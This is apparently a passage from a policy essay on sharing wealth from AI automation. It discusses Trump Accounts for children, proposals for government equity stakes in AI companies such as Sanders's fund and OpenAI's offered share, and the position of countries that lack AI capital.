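In 2025 the US Congress enacted a small form of UBC called Trump Accounts, which are tax-favoured accounts that invest children's money in funds tracking American shares. ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that parents had signed up 10 million children by October 2026, when the Treasury automatically enrolled the other 60 million. The government pays $1,000 to each child born from 2025 to 2028. Relatives, employers and donors can add money, and the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife Susan gave $6.25 billion to the programme.

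Even with automatic enrolment, a parent or guardian must claim the account through an app before the Treasury pays the $1,000, according to *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026). Families who never hear of the app are probably poorer than average, so the children who most need capital may be the most likely to miss out.

The accounts had received only $2.2 billion by October, or about $31 per child. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years, which would then earn $120 a year. At 20%, it grows to nearly $27,000. Trump predicted that the children would end up "quite rich", but that would require either very high returns or large contributions from relatives, which would mostly help children from rich families.

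Children get access at 18 for approved purposes such as university fees or buying a house. These uses make sense for people who expect to live on wages, but if wages disappear, they will have spent their capital on a degree with little market value or a house that produces no income. An account designed for full automation would pay out only the returns.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger plan, in which the federal government would take half of the major AI companies and hold the shares in a fund worth about $7 trillion, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026). The money would pay for dividends to citizens, housing and other public needs (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Roll Call, 2026). Most Americans polled in July supported making AI firms hand over half their stock (*AI wealth fund proposal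 wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, Tilo, 2026).

At a 5% return, a $7 trillion fund would pay each adult about $1,300 a year. It would have to grow 46-fold to replace the median wage at that return. The fund would affect control immediately, because half the votes would let the government block almost any shareholder decision, or choose the board if one other large owner agreed.

President Trump has also spoken of giving the public a stake. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters in June, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His administration had already taken shares in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for a public stake in the AI developers, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). The government got about 10% of Intel but no board seat, and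 it agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so a stake in an AI developer on the same terms would bring in money but almost no control.

AI developers have made proposals too. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026), OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", while Anthropic is not taking part. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth about $157 per American adult. If OpenAI became a hundred times as valuable, each adult's portion would be worth about $15,700, which is useful but not enough to live on.

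Companies may have their own reasons to offer shares. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A government that owned half of the industry through a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion if a safety rule cut the fund's value by a tenth. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the state would gain major control over these companies and a reason never to let them fail. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

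Kimball's objection applies strongly to large stakes in a few firms that the same government regulates, but much less to a fund like Norway's, which is spread so widely that it loses little if one company fails. Non-voting shares would also limit the government's power over firms, but they would give citizens income without control. Nobody has found a way to give the public real control of AI companies through the state without giving more power to whoever runs the state.

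### People in countries without the capital

A national fund pays the nation's citizens. Divided equally, Sanders's $7 trillion would give each American, including children, a stake of about $20,600, or each person on Earth about $850. AI may also take over work in Kenya or the Philippines, but their voters have no say over an American fund, and their governments can't tax data centres in Texas.

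Growiec and colleagues point out that a country's people lose the income from its machines whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems keep it. Inequality within the country might even look lower, because the richest owners would be elsewhere. A poor country that gave all its citizens equal shares in domestic capital would therefore be sharing out very little.

Countries can raise money by taxing the AI services that their people buy, or they can follow Trammell's advice and buy foreign shares early. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain, which would help pay for AI infrastructure and share the returns. Britain can afford to build some data centres at home. A country that can't would have to hold its assets abroad, where another government could freeze them, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. Russia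 still owned the reserves but couldn't spend or move them.

Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries would become even more valuable, but call hoping for it utopian. Voters in rich countries have so far given little to foreigners, and after full automation they would not need foreign workers either. The people with the least capital would then depend on governments they can't vote for.
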